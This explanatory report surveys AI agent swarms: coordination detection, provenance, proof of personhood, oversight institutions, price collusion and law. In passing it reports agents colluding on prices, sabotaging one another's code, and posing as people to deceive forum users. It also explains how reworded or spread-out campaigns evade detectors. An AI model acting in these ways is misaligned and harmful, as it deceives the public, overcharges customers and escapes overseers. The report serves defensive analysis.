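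People can also use the possibility of fakes to deny true evidence, which gives the guilty an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) offers indirect support from Sudan, in a study of comments on an AI-generated recording. Only 10 percent of the comments mentioned AI, while 37 percent expressed distrust of the source. Many commenters correctly rejected the recording, but largely because it conflicted with their political views. The same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine recording that hurt their side, although these comments do not show them doing so.

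Fear of a swarm can lead institutions to make mistakes. In an Australian defamation case, a lawyer told the court that foreign states might be targeting his client on X, and the judge said the posts had the hallmarks of a coordinated attack. A Lawfare author examined the accounts and found a crude network much like other commercial bot networks, with no evidence of a foreign state or a targeted attack. The air quality board in California would also have made a mistake if it had responded to false comments by ignoring all mass campaigns, because it would have silenced the real residents among them.

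### Do people withdraw?

Schroeder and colleagues predict that doubt will drive people into silence or closed groups, where they meet fewer opposing views. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for people who support one another's mental health online, feared that members would begin to doubt replies that people had written themselves. The researchers reported this fear but did not observe the doubt itself.

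The available measurements do not show people generally withdrawing from online discussion. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts asking for information rose by 5 percent relative to comparison communities, and rules out a fall of more than about 3 percent. But the researchers were testing whether people had turned to ChatGPT for answers, not whether they suspected one another of being bots. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* cites an experiment by Møller and colleagues with 680 participants, in which AI tools increased activity on social media but made the content seem less authentic. People may therefore keep taking part in discussions they trust less.

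### What warnings do

Warnings can make people more careful with a manipulative source. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested this by giving participants advice from an agent with a hidden incentive and showing some of them warnings that exposed its tactics. After everyone had learned of the incentive, the warned group still trusted the agent's advice less than the other group did, by about a third to half of a standard deviation. General trust in AI fell in both groups. The warnings increased this decline on only one of four measures, the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Because the researchers told both groups about the manipulation before the final measurement, it is unclear whether the manipulation itself or learning about it lowered general trust.

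Labels can also reduce trust in accurate information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirms that people consider the same text less accurate when it carries an AI label. The label also made readers less interested in the policy the text described, but did not significantly change their support for it or their concern about misinformation. The paper cites research by Hameleers and by Van der Meer and colleagues, who found that labeling one text as misinformation also reduced trust in unrelated information.

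AI labels and misinformation labels seem to have opposite effects on neighboring posts. Elmas describes an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) in which labeling some content as AI-generated made nearby unlabeled content seem more authentic. One possible explanation is that readers take an AI label as a sign that someone has checked the rest, whereas a misinformation label makes them think that anything might be false. Misplaced confidence in unlabeled posts helps any persona that escapes the label, whereas the harm from general suspicion falls on honest speakers.

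### When distrust is reasonable

Some distrust is justified. A reader of Retraction Watch's article argued that the Zurich experiment only broke a trust that was "misplaced to begin with". The forum's members did believe lies posted by the experiment's accounts, and agents can now invent a moving personal story in seconds. A stranger's unsupported story therefore deserves less weight than it once did, but it matters little who wrote an argument if readers can check it themselves.

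People may also rely more on sources they know. Schroeder and colleagues predict that some will return to professional journalism and verified outlets, which can be held responsible for what they publish. But they also predict that readers and ranking software will favor accounts with many followers or an official badge, which would give celebrities and politicians more influence and ordinary people less. Fewer people would then believe a nurse with no followers who truthfully reported a danger at a hospital.

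Small communities are another kind of known source. Another Retraction Watch reader belongs to a Reddit group devoted to one faction in a 15-year-old video game, and has no doubt that its members are human because many of them know one another well. That confidence is reasonable for friendships that began before language models became convincing, but less safe for newer members, any of whom could be an AI agent that has kept up a human persona for a long time.

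## Safeguards and responsibility for what a swarm does

People recognize AI-written text with only 50 to 52 percent accuracy, according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026). Most proposed safeguards therefore look for suspicious groups of accounts, make fake accounts more expensive, or reduce what operators earn from them.

### Detecting improbable coordination

A coordination detector compares what accounts do with what independent accounts would do. Suppose 300 accounts each have a 1 percent chance of posting about the local hospital in a given hour, so that three post on average. If 20 do, the detector raises an alarm, because independent accounts would reach that number in fewer than one in ten billion hours.

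The alarm shows that the accounts are not acting independently, but not that they are fake. The hospital may have announced that morning that its emergency room would close, or a residents' association may have asked members to post at seven o'clock. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that users also act alike without explicit coordination. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) counted ten times the usual number of Telegram messages about Gaza and Iran on the first day of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

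Swarms are also likely to be rare compared with genuine bursts of activity. Suppose a platform has 10,000 bursts in a month, and swarms cause 50 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the swarms and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine bursts will flag 45 swarms and 199 groups of real people, so more than four out of five flags are wrong. A stricter setting might flag only 10 genuine groups but miss half the swarms. A new movement whose members open accounts to post the same sample letter is especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because it looks more like a swarm than almost any other genuine group does.

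A method for detecting coordinated accounts can be accurate in one population but not in another. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) searched 174,458 AI agents for "puppets", or coordinated inauthentic accounts. It flagged any agent that posted unusually often, posted several times within seconds, repeated nearly identical text, or posted in a thread at the same moment as more than ten others. It flagged 115,232 agents, and a manual check of 200 found that 94 percent of the flags were correct. That figure was high partly because most of the agents were puppets. Even if the method missed none, it wrongly flagged about 6,900 of the other 66,000 agents, or roughly 10 percent. With the same error rates on a platform where 1 percent of accounts are puppets, only about 9 percent of the flags would be correct.

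Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors against more careful opponents. They inserted campaigns written by a language model into messages from 195 real Telegram channels, so they knew which messages were fake. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or dropped the links. A detector that compares meaning across languages found loud campaigns, including translated ones, but missed quiet ones. It also raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others, so a platform relying on it could unintentionally treat one side more harshly.

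Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms in simulated networks. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that every detector failed when they replaced the real channels with simulated ones, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning. Simulation can provide a campaign whose members are known, but it does not yet reproduce the variety of real people.

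Because attackers will learn to imitate grassroots movements, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor coordination continuously, submit to public audits, and disclose flagged accounts promptly so that mistakes can be found. They also propose "AI shields", optional tools that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. A swarm could abuse these tools by reporting its opponents as fake and vouching for its own personas. Even correct detection can cause harm. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues recall that Uganda's government blocked social media during the 2021 election after accounts linked to it were removed.

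### Proving where a post came from

A provenance record shows who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Software calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can later check that the signature and the file still match. The record disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or retypes the text. Most genuine posts have no record, so a missing one proves little. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the content is true. If the outlets that published articles by the invented Iranian journalists had signed them, the signatures would have been valid.

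Proof of personhood applies to accounts instead of files. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential. The person's device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so it can limit people to one account each but cannot link it to their accounts elsewhere. An operator running 500 personas on one website would need credentials from 500 people.

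Identity verification can exclude or endanger the people it is meant to protect. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that thieves can hijack verified accounts. In Egypt, opponents of the regime reduced the risk of retaliation by using accounts without personal information and deleting posts that called for protests. The October paper therefore supports letting verified users post under pseudonyms, with periodic checks and strong legal protection against unmasking. Symbolic subscription fees are another option, but a fee of a dollar a month would cost the operator of 500 personas only $500 a month.

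A proof-of-personhood credential cannot show who wrote a post. EU DisinfoLab's *From botnets to AI swarms* describes "cyborg propaganda", which spreads through verified human accounts. Someone could rent out a credential or let an agent write under it, so proof of personhood limits the number of accounts more reliably than it keeps AI out of a discussion.

Agent identifiers, by contrast, let an agent declare that it is an agent and who is responsible for it. If 40 comments in a consultation come from agents with the same operator, officials can treat them as one source. The signatures that agents invented at OpenAI were weaker, since they only linked messages to the same unknown sender. Identifiers are useful only if a registry connects each key to a person or company and other parties check it. A malicious operator can avoid the system by having its agents pose as people, unless the website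 also requires proof of personhood from anyone without an identifier. Someone who steals a company's key could also act in its name.

### Removing the income

Platforms can benefit from fake accounts, because these accounts increase the activity figures on which advertising income depends. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, discount artificial likes and views when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. They also propose disrupting the companies that sell fake engagement.

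These measures would hurt a business such as the Malaysian platform that sold artificial views, but a government trying to influence an election does not need advertising income. They could also harm honest accounts, since someone could buy fake likes for a rival's post to make it look manipulated. Discounting the fake likes is therefore safer than punishing the account that received them.

Platforms may resist measures that reduce their income. Schroeder and colleagues suggest excluding platforms that do not comply from advertising markets and app stores. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers selectively against platforms it dislikes.

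### An observatory for influence operations

No single platform can see all of a campaign that runs across several. In an early version of their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues proposed an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. Its board would include government delegates, technologists and civil society representatives. It would collect anonymized signals from platforms and AI companies, rate each incident by how certain its origin is and how much harm it is likely to cause, and keep a public database.

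The published article replaced this central body with a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organizations and international institutions. The network would standardize evidence but impose no penalties, and regulators would act on its verified reports. A network is harder for one government to control, but this one would have no power to demand data. According to EU DisinfoLab, the plan also includes a shared classification of swarms, a collection of cases and prototype AI shields. The October paper adds that regional bodies such as the African Union could run early-warning networks around elections and ceasefire talks.

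An observatory would depend on access to data, which researchers need to regain, says Schroeder, as quoted by SINTEF, the Norwegian institute where he works. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that even the invited investigators of the OpenAI incident made major findings only after the company supplied more complete data. An observatory would also need to be careful about publishing accusations, because its authority would make a false one against a real movement especially damaging.

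### Testing groups as well as single models

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that making each agent more intelligent or better aligned does not naturally produce good coordination. In idw's *The next generation of disinformation*, David Garcia, a coauthor of the *Science* article, similarly calls for studying how agents behave in large groups. The naming games show why this is needed, because groups developed strong preferences that no test of an agent without a history would have revealed.

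A developer could test groups of agents of different sizes and on different networks, adding a liar, a cheat the group accepts, or a committed minority. One measure of a group's robustness would be the size of the smallest minority that overturns a convention. Other measures could include how many agents make the same mistake and how often a decisive private fact reaches the rest of the group.

Such tests quickly become expensive. Ten models form 45 pairs, even before the developer varies group size, memory or the network. A company may also be unable to test its agents with a competitor's unreleased models. Schroeder and colleagues want developers to give models standardized persuasion tests, but testing one agent at a time would not measure the added pressure people feel when several agents agree.

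### Designing the shared environment

Well-behaved agents may fare badly in an environment that rewards bad behavior. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats warned to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey and return empty, while the other ten bring home a catch. If nothing changes, fewer boats will obey next time. Bariach and Law argue that developers should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves.

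A simple limit on how often each agent could make requests would have reduced the damage when agents overwhelmed a job system with 2.4 million requests. Other problems require rules about how agents behave. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people what rules should govern swarms that run, for example, a laboratory or an online shop. Such rules could cover which agents may join, how they must treat one another, what happens when they misbehave, and when they may act in the real world. A laboratory might let agents design experiments freely but require a person's approval before they operate equipment.

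An agent is hard to penalize because it has no savings or career to lose, and its operator can replace it with a copy. Penalties therefore have to restrict the agent's access or fall on its operator. Shared rules also give considerable power to whoever writes them, especially if agents have to use one company's platform to reach customers.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The design of a market can also help agents do harm. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for the same product and charge 16, and 300 customers always choose the lowest price. Each seller earns 600 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 wins every customer and earns 1,797, but only until the others follow. Repeated cuts push everyone's price toward 10. If all three expect any cut to be matched at once, each has good reason to stay at 16, even without an agreement.

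Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind. All had the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

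Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because fierce competition would also bring every seller to the same price, close to 10. The price level matters, and it stayed above the competitive level in the experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Baronchelli notes that Calvano and colleagues had already found the same with much simpler learning algorithms. Agents therefore do not need language to reach such prices. All these markets were simulated. In a real one, new sellers, different costs and customers who do not always choose the lowest price could make high prices harder to maintain.

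US and EU competition law mainly targets agreements and other coordination between companies. If each company's agent only responds to public prices, a regulator may find nothing to prosecute, even when customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Hiding or delaying prices would make it harder for agents to match each other's prices, but it would also stop customers from comparing offers. Limiting how often sellers can change prices would still let customers compare offers, but it could also slow honest price cuts.

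### Could the swarm itself be responsible?

Sometimes a group causes harm that nobody can trace to any one person's decision. The philosopher Christian List discusses such "responsibility gaps" in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*. The law can fill this gap for corporations by holding the company itself liable, and List considers this a possible template for AI.

List counts a group as an agent in its own right only if it represents its environment, has goals, and can act on that environment to pursue them. A corporation can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not. A swarm with a shared record, a common goal and access to tools might qualify. The sellers in the pricing game probably would not, since each pursued only its own profit. The idea of group agency is therefore least useful for outcomes that no single agent brought about, even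 though those are the cases where it seems most needed.

Punishment is another problem, as List points out. A court can take a corporation's assets, but a swarm may own nothing, and all its agents may have stopped running before the trial begins. Legal status for swarms could also protect the companies that launch them, much as limited liability protects shareholders. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the operator liable or requiring insurance.

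Baronchelli looks to institutions, rather than the swarm, to deal with terms that no user authorized. He expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with no one able to settle disputes between platforms. He proposes dividing powers among institutions, as markets do, instead of giving them to the single sovereign that Thomas Hobbes favored. In a stock market, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can order compensation. Some of these powers have to be used very quickly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US markets plunged, partly because of automated trading, and largely recovered within about half an hour.

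Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by many agents together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Dividing powers among institutions does not guarantee this, because each may refer the complaint to another. Agents may also deal across borders with no common record, unlike stock market members, who are registered and whose every trade is recorded. Victims also have to notice the harm before they can complain, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice it.

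### Should governments outlaw large swarms?

Calls for stricter regulation grew after the OpenAI incident (Wright, 2026, *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*). In *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents, and doubts that agents can reliably monitor one another. The Google DeepMind researchers he cites are counting on such monitoring, but admit that the problem is still unsolved.

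The number of agents is a poor measure of danger, though. Three agents were enough to sabotage one another's programming work, and three can match prices. A legislator would also have to define what counts as a single swarm. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, and a thousand companies with one agent each can create a large population that nobody launched. Operators using open-weight models on their own machines could ignore the ban.

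A ban would also prevent some useful work, though perhaps less than the size of recent swarms suggests. The main benefit of a swarm is speed, according to an analysis by Toby Ord that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent for the same performance, but could in theory finish in half the time. Ten times as many agents achieved only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. A single agent might therefore do much of the same work if it could keep going long enough and people were willing to wait. Limiting what unsupervised groups can do, such as spending money or using the open internet, would address the danger more directly than limiting their size.

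### What the law covers in December 2026

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark artificial content so that software can detect it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add these marks. Anyone who uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that use, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

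The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating swarms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Platforms of any size must explain most restrictions to affected users, and all but the smallest must let those users complain, which gives a wrongly flagged movement a way to respond.

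In the United States, a California law in effect since 2019 prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. Maine passed a law in 2025 on chatbots that could mislead consumers. A federal rule from 2024 prohibits knowingly buying or selling fake followers and views to misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes.

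| Law | What it regulates | Does it reach coordinated groups? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Individual AI systems and their output | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks on very large platforms | Yes, through the platform's duties |
| California's bot law | Deceptive use of a bot | Only one bot at a time |
| US rule on fake followers and views | Trade in fake popularity | Partly, if the purpose is commercial |
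| US and EU competition law | Coordination between companies | Only if regulators can show more than independent reactions |

The disclosure laws would not stop an operator from running 500 agents that all identify themselves as AI. None of these laws requires the operator to reveal that the agents have the same owner, so the agents could still make one opinion look like many.
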